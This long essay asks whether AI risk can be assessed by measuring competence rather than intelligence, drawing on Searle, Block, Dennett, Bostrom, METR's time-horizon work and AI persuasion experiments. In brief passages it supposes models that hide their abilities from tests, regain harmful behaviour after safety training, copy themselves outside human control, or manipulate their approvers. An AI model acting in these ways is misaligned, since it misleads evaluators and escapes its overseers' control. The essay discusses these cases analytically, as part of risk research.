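In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, which is what the speaker actually says. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines need the same distinction but rarely use it.

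A person or machine can fail a test and still have the ability being tested. Babies drop their toys because their hands are clumsy, not because they don't know that things fall. When psychologists show them an object floating in mid-air, they stare at it for longer than at one resting on a surface. Image classifiers can fail for similarly superficial reasons. One called AlexNet labels a certain pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle", but it has to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer "none of these". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from a few of the same labels, the people's choices matched the machines' more often than chance would predict.

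*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case involving a false-belief test, which checks whether someone can work out what a misinformed person will think. A language model that couldn't answer in the required format could still show this ability in the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers.

Some failures remain after testers have made every reasonable allowance. Researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language, since chimpanzees can't pronounce English. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone compares this with an experiment in which Kim and colleagues trained nine image classifiers to judge, among other things, whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, which people learn from six examples, the best classifier was still near chance after a million. The images were simple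 and there were only two possible answers, so the test format is unlikely to explain the failure. The classifiers date from before 2020, so the result doesn't show what current models can do.

A passed test can also mislead. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives the example of BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. McCoy and colleagues found that shortcuts, such as answering yes whenever the statements shared enough words, could explain most of its success. When they wrote examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, BERT did much worse.

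According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), researchers who study language models use the distinction almost entirely to discount successes, while psychologists who study people also use it to discount failures. Rarely questioning failures is a bad habit in risk assessment. If a model fails a test of some dangerous ability only because of the answer format, its developer may release it believing it is harmless.

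Chomsky used "competence" to mean a speaker's knowledge of their language, leaving aside practical limits such as a short memory. Here it means what a system can bring about with the resources it has, because that is what matters for risk. A memory limit therefore counts unless someone can remove it. A model that can state the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi but loses its place after forty moves may have competence in Chomsky's sense. In the sense used here, it isn't competent at solving the puzzle move by move, though it may be competent at solving it once someone lets it write and run a program.

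### What it means for a model to be able to do something

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin argue that a model may be unable to do something even if it reliably does it under some set of conditions, because it can get the right answer by coincidence. If a user tells a model to reply "57" to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will answer correctly every time, but this is no evidence that it can add.

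They propose a conditional analysis instead. A model is able to do X if, under some background conditions, such as a particular wording of the prompt, it reliably succeeds in doing X when its output is best explained by its being directed at doing X. More crudely, the model would reliably succeed if it tried.

Harding and Sharadin don't want to assume that models have intentions, so they offer a behavioural test for "trying". A model counts as trying to add if its answer changes when the sum changes (for instance, from 23 + 34 to 24 + 34) and stays the same when only the wording changes (from "+" to "plus"). The model that always replies "57" fails the first part. A model told to give a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second. A model that passes both parts but gets its sums wrong counts as trying to add and failing.

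To evaluate a model, testers ask it many questions, discard the responses that don't attempt an answer, and calculate the success rate for the rest. They repeat this with different prompts and settings, and judge the model by its highest success rate. This makes sense for dangerous abilities, because a determined attacker will also look for the prompt that works best.

The analysis also helps explain what safety training does. Developers train models on human preferences so that they refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin think this usually makes a model much less likely to attempt a harmful task, without removing its ability to succeed if it tries. They point out that a cleverly worded prompt or a little more training often brings the harmful behaviour back. Likewise, if a filter blocked every harmful output, the deployed product would be unable to do the harm, but the model behind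 the filter would still have the ability.

The difficulty is that some models might be unable to try. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that it had lost the ability. Philosophers raised the same objection to conditional accounts of human ability in the 1960s. Harding and Sharadin mention a possible repair, which is to require that the model have some real chance of doing something that would produce the result if it tried to do it. A model with no chance of starting would then lack the ability.

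In practice, testers can't show that no prompt will ever work, so they should be slow to treat a refusal as an inability. If a model refuses 99 requests out of 100, testers have only one answer to judge, and Harding and Sharadin accept that this would be weak evidence. They suggest giving the model a small amount of extra training. If that is enough to make it succeed, it probably had the ability already.

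The behavioural test could also miss a model that hides what it can do. If a model always gave an answer one higher than the correct sum, its answers would change with the numbers but not with the wording. The test would therefore count it as trying to add and failing, although it must be able to add to be wrong so consistently. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their test is only one way to judge what an output is directed at, and that researchers may need to look inside the model.

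### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for the ability to do something well without understanding what one is doing or why. *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009) begins with a critic of Darwin who complained in 1868 that, according to the theory of evolution, making a perfect and beautiful machine doesn't require knowing how to make one. Dennett thinks the critic described the theory correctly and that the theory is true. Natural selection produced hearts and eyes without understanding anything. A cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing the other eggs out of the nest, but it doesn't need to know that this is why it pushes them.

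Dennett thinks Alan Turing made a similar discovery about arithmetic. Before Turing, "computers" were people who did calculations for a living, and many had mathematics degrees. Turing showed that a machine could do the same work without knowing what arithmetic is.

Termites were another of Dennett's favourite examples. According to Tufts Now's *Why Are There Minds* (2017), the Australian cathedral termite builds mounds that regulate the temperature and gases in its underground colonies, without knowing that they do. Dennett compared a termite mound with the Sagrada Família, a church in Barcelona that looks similar but that the architect Antoni Gaudí planned in advance. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* objects that if the brain is itself rather like a termite colony, as Dennett also held, it isn't obvious where Gaudí's foresight came from.

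The examples show that a thing can produce complicated and useful results without understanding them, but understanding may still affect what it can do. Gaudí could have designed a theatre if asked, whereas termites go on building mounds. Termites are competent only in a narrow range of conditions, and understanding may be one of the things that widen that range. Natural selection has produced a far greater variety of designs than Gaudí or termites, but it took billions of years.

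Dennett thought that comprehension comes in degrees, and he didn't draw a sharp line between it and competence. He thought that as a system's competence grows, the claim that it comprehends nothing sounds "less and less persuasive". His phrase "competence without comprehension" therefore gives little support to anyone who is sure that a highly capable AI understands nothing.

### A machine that looks up its answers

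In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine with enormous competence and, he argued, no intelligence. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation between two people in which at least one of them always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. After the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and types the fourth. It can continue this way for an hour, whatever the judge says. The lookup table that Tim Maudlin raised against Chen and colleagues is similar.

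Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He uses the machine to refute a definition of conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. The machine has that capacity, so if it still isn't intelligent, intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but holds that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner workings.

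Either way, the machine is competent at conversation. It passes Harding and Sharadin's test for trying, at least within the hour, because its replies depend on what the judge says. They think it fair to say that someone who has memorised every Ming vase can tell Ming vases from forgeries, though by an unusual method. The same reasoning applies to Block's machine. If the programmers had modelled its replies on a skilled con artist instead of Aunt Bertha, people who talked to it could lose their savings.

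Nobody could build Block's machine, however, because it would have to store a reply to every possible conversation. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. That would allow (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. That is a fair answer if the question is what "intelligence" means, but a risk assessor is concerned with machines that people can build. Those machines can't store every reply, so one that copes well with a wide range of new questions must be working out at least some of its answers. That is a reason to expect it to cope with other new questions too, whether or not anyone calls this understanding.

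The way a system works can matter even to an assessor with no interest in intelligence. Block describes a man, Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His play looks brilliant, but with only one opponent he would have no moves to copy. Someone who knew his method could predict that he would lose such a game without seeing it. Similarly, an assessor who discovers that a model has memorised a test knows not to expect the same score on new questions.

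### Whether competence is a definition of intelligence under another name

A critic could object that "competence at achieving goals" is itself a definition of intelligence. It is close to Newell and Simon's definition and to the one Legg and Hutter turned into a formula. If so, people who claim to do without a definition have renamed one of the rival definitions. They would also have to answer Block, whose machine counts against definitions of this kind.

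The objection succeeds against anyone who says intelligence simply is competence at achieving goals. Yudkowsky and Soares, who use "intelligence" to describe a machine's capabilities, could reply that they are only explaining how they use the word. Chalmers would allow that, much as he allows numbered terms such as intelligence-1. But Yudkowsky and Soares would then need separate arguments for anything else people associate with intelligence, such as good judgment.

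A risk assessor can avoid the objection by naming particular competences, such as breaking into a certain kind of network or persuading a stranger to give away a password. Each has its own result, conditions, success rate and resources, and none implies anything about what intelligence is. Block's machine is not a counterexample, because a machine that gets the password has achieved the result regardless of how it found the words. The assessor also doesn't need to decide whether the system has goals of its own, because the tester can supply the goal.

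This reply works well for dangers that people can name and test, although testers still have to decide what counts as, say, persuading someone. Harding and Sharadin point out that every test of a capability depends on such a choice, and that if the choice is poor, even a high score is weak evidence of the capability.

The reply is less successful when assessors have to judge untested competences. Most capabilities have no benchmark of their own, as Harding and Sharadin note, so people estimate them from scores on more general tests. If someone concludes that a model could probably help design a weapon because it is good at mathematics and programming, they are assuming that these abilities tend to go together. That assumption is about something very like general intelligence. Researchers can check it by comparing many models' scores on different tasks, without first agreeing on a definition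 of intelligence, but they can't infer it from a list of separate competences.

Arguments about superintelligence are the hardest to restate as a list of competences. They concern a system that could achieve almost any goal, perhaps by methods no human has thought of, so nobody can name all the relevant competences in advance. These arguments can use "competence at achieving goals" as a working definition of intelligence, even if other people prefer a different one. But their conclusions then rest much more on theory than on measured competence, because nobody can yet test such a system.

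## The argument that competence is what matters

### Replacing the question

Alan Turing began his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" by asking whether machines can think. Answering this would have required definitions of "machine" and "think", and he thought that taking them from ordinary usage would amount to settling the matter by opinion poll. So he replaced the question with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and tries to tell which is which. People can play the game to find out how well a machine does. Turing admitted that a machine might think in some way of its own and still lose, so losing wouldn't prove that it couldn't think.

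Turing's imitation game measures one competence, passing for human in conversation, and he didn't offer it as a test of danger. He went back to the word "think" when he discussed danger the following year. Wilks (2019) quotes his warning that if a machine can think, "it might think more intelligently than we do". Turing added that people might keep such machines in check by turning off the power at strategic moments, but would still feel humbled.

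Searle and Block both hold that a machine could behave exactly like a person and still lack a mind or intelligence. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) says he thinks they are wrong, but he doesn't want his argument that self-improving machines could become superintelligent to depend on that dispute. He therefore stipulates that "intelligence" in the argument refers only to behaviour and dispositions to behave, and that behaviour means a system's physical outputs. If machines produce outputs that look superintelligent, he says, they will transform the world whether or not they are conscious. The stipulation doesn't show that anyone will build such machines, but it stops people from using Searle's and Block's objections to dismiss the machines' effects.

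The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a similar position in *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide public. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a 2015 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the two relevant passages. In one, Bostrom calls his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia" (what experiences feel like from the inside). In the other, a footnote, he makes no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about things. He believes it could, but doesn't think the book's concerns depend on it.

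The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the idea its best-known wording in a Reddit Q&A, which Tegmark (2015) reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." People who quote this often leave out the condition in his next sentence, that an AI very good at achieving its goals means trouble if those goals don't match ours. As an illustration, he noted that people building a hydroelectric dam will flood an anthill in the valley even though they don't hate ants.

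Stuart Russell made the point more precisely in a reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks and others, which MIRI quotes. His concern is "the ability to make high-quality decisions", where a decision's quality depends on how well its expected results score on the objective that people gave the machine. If a system controls n variables and its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extremes. Suppose a program runs a dam and its objective counts only the money that the electricity earns. It can earn slightly more by holding all the water back until evening, when prices are high, a trick that a less competent program might never find. The objective doesn't count the fish downstream, so the program lets the river run dry every day.

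In 2023 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed that people discussing catastrophic risks should say "capabilities" or "competence" instead of "intelligence". Krakovna argued that people define intelligence differently, connect it with consciousness, or dismiss the risks because nobody has defined it well. As Krakovna puts it, the basic case for catastrophic risk is that the world is on course to build generally capable AI systems within a few decades, and that such systems would probably outcompete or overpower people. Both claims are easier to discuss and check when stated in terms of capabilities. Krakovna would still use "intelligence" when asking whether a machine really understands the world.

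Replacing "intelligence" with "competence" helps mainly when particular competences are named, because "generally capable" is about as vague as "intelligent". Some readers also objected that "intelligence" helps explain why so many abilities improve together, as Krakovna expects them to.

### The argument step by step

People usually give the argument in a sentence or two. It has four premises:

1. A harm is an effect: something that happens to people or to things they value.
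2. An AI system's effects depend on what it can do, what it actually does, and where people have placed it.
3. People can find out about all of these without deciding whether the system is intelligent, reasons or understands.
4. People can measure what the system can do.

The weak competence claim follows: people can assess the risk by measuring competence, without a settled definition of intelligence.

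The strong competence claim, that measured competence is enough for the whole assessment, doesn't follow. It would need the further premise that once assessors know what a system can do, it makes no difference what the system actually does or where people have placed it. That premise contradicts premise 2, so anyone who accepts this argument for the weak claim has a reason to reject the strong one. Predicting that a competent enough future machine would obtain whatever access it lacked doesn't save the strong claim, because test scores don't establish that prediction.

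Premise 1 is true of most of the harms people worry about, though not of every wrong. Suppose a lonely man believes that a companion program loves him, and he dies happy, still believing it. Whether anything bad happened to him may depend on whether the program could love. If machines can suffer, some of the harm could also happen to them. The MIRI essay accepts that people would have to consider a conscious AI's well-being, but doubts that learning it was conscious would change what anyone expected it to do to humans. It points out that people can plan for bears without knowing whether bears are conscious.

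Few people would dispute premise 2. Chalmers relies on something like it when he says that a system with a capacity may fail to use it because of a lack of motivation or unfavourable circumstances.

Premise 3 is the controversial one, but it allows that understanding or consciousness may affect what a machine can do. A machine might need something like human consciousness to plan as well as people do, and MIRI concedes that nobody can rule this out. Assessors could still measure how well the machine plans, but they would be less sure what to expect from the next result, as with any result they can't explain.

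Premise 4 holds for a competence such as breaking into networks, but not for one such as overpowering humanity.

### Searle's objection

In 2014 John Searle reviewed *Superintelligence* and concluded that computers rising up on their own and killing people was "not a real danger". His reasons go back to the Chinese room, an argument he first published in 1980.

In a version he later wrote for Scientific American, Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass him bunches of symbols, and he follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. Without his knowing it, one bunch might be a question about his favourite colour, and his reply might mean that he likes blue best but is also fond of green. If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, so he passes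 Turing's test without understanding any Chinese.

The rule book corresponds to a program and Searle to the computer running it. He concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because a program deals only in syntax (the shapes of symbols and the rules for arranging them) and understanding requires semantics (what the symbols mean). The best-known answer is that the whole room understands Chinese even though the man inside it doesn't. Most of the replies to his 2014 review would work even if he were right about the room.

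Searle's second argument depends on a distinction between observer-independent and observer-relative facts. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives his examples. Mountains and molecules exist whatever anyone thinks, while money and marriage exist only through people's attitudes.

Searle thinks that computation in a machine, like money, depends on people treating it as such. When he adds 2 and 2, the adding really takes place in his mind. When a pocket calculator does it, only its electrical states change, and these changes count as adding because people interpret them that way. The philosopher Preston notes that this argument concedes less to Searle's opponents than the Chinese room does. In the Chinese room, Searle accepts that the computer runs a program. Here he holds that even this is true only relative to someone's interpretation.

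Searle then applies this to the danger from AI:

- Digital computers aren't conscious.
- Without consciousness there are no real beliefs, desires or motives, only behaviour that people have designed to look as if it came from them.
- A superintelligence that maliciously set out to destroy humanity would need a real motive.
- Therefore no digital computer will do so.

Searle compares a person with the spell-checking program on a laptop. A commenter on Forumite's *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022) doesn't see how this comparison could show that no computational system has any psychological states.

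Searle's conclusion is narrower than it sounds. He denies that an ordinary computer could turn on people without a malicious human behind it, but he finds it easy to imagine someone programming robots to kill every human they recognise. He says that "appropriate behavior" is enough for many purposes, and asks who cares whether a computer is conscious if it can fly planes, drive cars and win at chess. He also thinks that people might one day build a conscious machine. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) quotes a passage in which he points out that an artificial heart really pumps blood, which a computer model of a heart does not. An artificial brain would similarly have to duplicate the causal powers of a real one, perhaps using quite different materials.

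Levine argues in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* that computers are no more likely to rise up than tables and chairs, because none of them want anything, so people should worry about what other people do. But a chess program, unlike a table, changes its plan when its opponent blocks it.

### Replies to Searle

According to MIRI, Searle was answering a claim Bostrom hadn't made. Bostrom mainly worries about a system that becomes very good at planning and testing scientific hypotheses. Like an invasive species that drives its rivals to extinction, such a system wouldn't need to hate people to harm them. It might treat them as resources or competitors simply because plans that did so ranked highest by its own criteria.

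MIRI also gives the real example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 when faulty code made millions of automated trading decisions in 45 minutes. The code wasn't malicious. But the losses ended within the hour, so this was an accident and not a loss of control, and it is poor evidence that a machine could keep people from stopping it.

MIRI says that Bostrom has to assume three things. The first is that faulty code can have effects in the real world, as it did at Knight Capital. The second is that programmers could build something like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, but skilled at arranging physical objects instead of chess pieces. The third is that a mismatch between what the programmers intended and what they wrote would do more than make the machine useless. People can reasonably doubt the last two, but they can argue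 about them without mentioning consciousness.

Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* lists other dangers that don't require malice. A machine might delude itself about what it observes, or it might alter the people whose approval it is supposed to earn so that they approve more readily. Both are forms of wireheading. People may also be too busy competing with one another to guard against these dangers.

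Hibbard says Searle "has this backwards" when Searle writes that behaviour is irrelevant if the inner processes are wrong. This criticism is slightly unfair, because Searle was discussing how to build an artificial brain, and a brain without the right inner processes would fail by his standards. The criticism applies better to what Searle says about danger.

Those replies try to show that a machine can be dangerous without malice. Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, argues that an unconscious machine could also do whatever a malicious one would. Searle has admitted that a computer could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a computer would need internal structures that function like beliefs and desires, which Häggström calls z-beliefs and z-desires ("z" for "zombie"). Since a person can come to want to wipe out humanity,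 a computer that duplicates human behaviour must be able to form the matching z-desire.

This is the most effective reply to Searle because it relies only on claims he already accepts. To avoid it, he would have to take back his admission that a computer could duplicate the behaviour. But it proves only that a computer could form such a z-desire, not that any computer is likely to.

Testers can check whether a machine will persist when blocked by closing off one route and watching whether it finds another, and they can do this without knowing whether it has real malice. This answers an objection Searle might raise, that real malice still matters because it helps predict what an enemy will do next. A burglar with a grudge who finds the locks changed will look for another way in, whereas rainwater kept out by a mended roof will not.

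The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord also published a refutation of Searle's review, and Pietarinen (2016) tried to refute Bringsjord in *What your computer still can't know*. Pietarinen holds that information belongs to signs and that signs need minds to interpret them, so a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can't compute information of any consequence unless someone observes its output. Even if Pietarinen is right about information, that gives us little reason to think machines are safe. A computer connected to a valve can flood a building while nobody is looking at the screen. Some harms do require a mind to interpret the machine's output, as with a fraudulent email, but the victim does that interpreting.

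People can accept Searle's view of machine minds and still reject his view of the danger. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle had criticised in the same review, agreed in The New York Review of Books that digital systems can't think or know. He called them "no cleverer than a toaster", but said that they outperform people at more and more tasks, largely because people have rearranged the world to suit these systems. Floridi thought the pressing problem was what the machines can achieve in these surroundings. Searle's published answer was about the nature of information and didn't address this. At the other extreme, at least one philosopher who co-wrote *AI Survival Stories* takes talk of an AI's goals literally. People with either view can accept the argument from competence.

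### A chess program and an autopilot

Searle says that nobody can literally play chess without being conscious. In his view, Kasparov knew when a knight was threatening his queen, while Deep Blue knew nothing. MIRI responds by imagining a giant chessboard on which Deep Blue controls a robot knight that can crush people. Anyone trapped on the board would care how good Deep Blue was at winning, not whether it met the definition of a chess player.

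This doesn't quite answer Searle, who already accepts that behaviour is enough for winning at chess. He doubts that a machine could set out to do something on its own. Häggström has another example that better addresses this doubt. A chess program scores positions with a formula and adjusts the numbers in it by playing many fast games against itself. It may end up giving a high score to positions that combine certain pawn structures with both rooks on the c-file. It will then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. Searle can deny that the program really wants its rooks there, but its opponent still has to deal with them.

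Part of the disagreement is about what "on its own" means. For Searle, a machine acts on its own only if the motive is really the machine's. In a looser sense, it acts on its own whenever it does something that nobody told it to do. The chess program moves its rooks on its own only in the looser sense, but that is enough to beat someone, and it would be enough to hurt someone if the program controlled more than a chessboard. But people gave the program its final aim of winning, and it can only make legal moves, so the example shows only that a machine can find its own means to an end that people chose. It takes further argument to show that some machine will find it useful to disable its operators and will be able to do so.

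The autopilot is a difficult case for both sides. Suppose a pilot sets one to hold 10,000 metres, and a faulty sensor starts to read too high. The autopilot pushes the nose down, and may do so again if the pilot pulls the nose up without switching the autopilot off.

Flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX also shows that a machine can work against people without malice or any other motive. In 2018 and 2019, false readings from a sensor caused the software to repeatedly force down the noses of two airliners while the pilots struggled to pull up. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

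But the software was dangerous partly because it was incompetent. A more competent system would have noticed that the faulty sensor's readings made no sense. Boeing had also given the software control over part of the tail and let it rely on one sensor at a time. Hawking's contrast between malice and competence leaves out incompetent machines with a lot of power. The effects of greater competence also depend on the task. An autopilot that gets better at flying usually makes its passengers safer, while a chess program that gets better at chess makes its opponents more likely to lose. Assessors therefore learn little about risk from a system's competence unless they also know what it is competent at and who could be worse off as a result.

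### What would follow if Searle were right

If Searle is right about machine minds, his argument affects who can be blamed when a machine does harm. A killing is normally murder only if the killer had a certain state of mind, such as an intention to kill. A machine with no intentions couldn't be a murderer, and resenting it would be as misplaced as resenting a landslide. A company couldn't excuse itself by saying that its product had decided to do harm. People would have to look for responsibility among those who built, sold and used the machine. Searle's argument doesn't settle how much blame they deserve for harm that none of them foresaw.

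Whether computers can be conscious also matters for how people treat them. If a computer can't be conscious, it can't suffer, so nobody wrongs it by switching it off. An assessor who had counted harm to AI systems as a possible harm could then exclude it, at least for digital computers.

Ned O'Gorman, who wrote the Hedgehog Review article, isn't reassured by Searle, because people already behave as though computers believe and desire things. He considers this a greater danger than any future machine that really does. Someone who thinks a program cares about them may trust its advice too much, and Searle's argument would give them a reason to be more careful.

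Searle would also be right that a computer won't rebel out of pride or resentment, and the MIRI essay doesn't claim it will. The essay warns of a machine that plans well and is indifferent to people. Searle's argument gives no reason to think such a machine is impossible.

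## How planning, persuasion and scientific ability are measured

The argument from competence depends on being able to measure what an AI system can do. Researchers now have tests of how well systems carry out long tasks, change people's minds and do some parts of scientific research. These tests score a finished program, a person's opinion or the answer to a calculation, so researchers don't have to decide whether the system used reasoning to get that result.

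### Planning and long tasks

Planning is hard to score on its own, because the result also depends on luck and on small slips in execution, such as typing errors. Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a broader measure, the length of the tasks a system can complete. Long tasks usually require a plan, and they give the system many chances to go wrong and recover.

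Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They collected 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. A much harder one, making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster, takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and Kwa and colleagues used the average time of those who succeeded as the task's length. AI agents, which are models connected to tools such as a computer for running code, then tried each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues used a program to score each attempt, then counted it as a success or a failure.

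Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. To describe how quickly their success rate falls, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how much the agent's chances of success change each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the formula gives 50%, so an agent's time horizon is the length of task it should complete half the time.

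Suppose an agent has a time horizon of four hours and β is 0.6.

- A one-hour task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so the agent's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%.
- A sixteen-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance is 1 / (1 + e^(1.2)), or about 23%.
- For an 80% chance, β times the number of halvings has to equal ln(0.8/0.2), which is about 1.39. That takes 2.31 halvings, which brings 240 minutes down to about 48.

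By the same arithmetic, this agent would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of little more than a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, much as in the example.

The time horizon measures the length of a task by how long it would take a person, and agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, so an agent may reliably succeed at some tasks of that length and reliably fail at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.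 A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

Kwa and colleagues also read some of the models' failed attempts, which give more direct evidence about planning. In 12 of 31 failures, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that hadn't worked. o1, a later reasoning model, did this in only 2 of 32 failures but gave up too early in 16. The researchers attributed 4 of GPT-4's failures and 6 of o1's to poor planning or a poor choice of tools. The comparison is rough because the tasks o1 failed were harder.

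#### Results up to November 2026

In early 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase in a year. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached a time horizon of 27 hours. In coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

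According to the rest of that post's title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set METR (2026) introduced in January took people eight hours or more, and by May METR was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. Harder tasks are expensive to make. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of paid work.

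Work that has no definite right answer is also difficult to score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its own researchers judged the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of problems whose answers a program can check, but choosing a research direction is harder to train this way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that models may not have made the same gains in other kinds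 of work.

#### How far to trust the number

An AI agent's time horizon depends on which people are timed doing the tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on some of METR's own programming jobs as the people who maintained the code. An agent would therefore have a much longer horizon if it were based on the contractors' times than on the maintainers'. The times METR gives for its tasks are closer to what a new employee or freelancer would need.

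The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make individual horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that the time a task takes people does not consistently predict how hard it is for AI. Thirty-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for models than two-minute tasks, so in that range a small improvement in a model can make its horizon many times longer.

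Models do less well at real jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work that Epoch AI needed done, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to estimate the METR-style horizons from a different index of model ability, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the estimation alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

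Kwa and colleagues connect long tasks with two dangers: AI systems that develop weapons of mass destruction on their own, and systems that copy themselves and keep running outside human control. Either would take many steps and a lot of recovery from mistakes, which METR's tasks test. But the system would also face people trying to stop it and situations in which it couldn't easily tell whether a step had worked, and METR's tasks contain little of either. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, though they were improving at those just as fast.

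### Persuasion

To measure persuasion, researchers ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, have them talk to a persuader, and ask again. People's answers may change even if nobody tries to persuade them, so the researchers randomly assign some participants to a control group that talks about something unrelated. If the control group moves from 50 to 51 on a 100-point scale and the others move from 50 to 64, the persuader's effect is 13 points, whether or not the persuader understood the subject.

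Salvi and colleagues ran an early experiment on AI persuasion, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They had 820 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received personal information about the participant. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.7% higher than in debates between two people. For someone with a 50% chance of moving towards a human opponent's view, this would mean about a 64% chance of moving towards GPT-4's. The true increase in the odds could plausibly be anything from 26% to 161%. Without the personal information, GPT-4's advantage over human opponents was small enough to be due to chance.

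*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, December 2025) describes a much larger experiment, in which personal information mattered less. The experiment tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more so. Both methods worked mainly by getting the model to present more information, but they also made its claims less accurate.

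#### AI against expert persuaders

In those studies, AI had faced mostly ordinary members of the public or no human rival. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched it against skilled persuaders who competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Both the AI and the humans argued for positions on British policy in typed conversations, which usually lasted about 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

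| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
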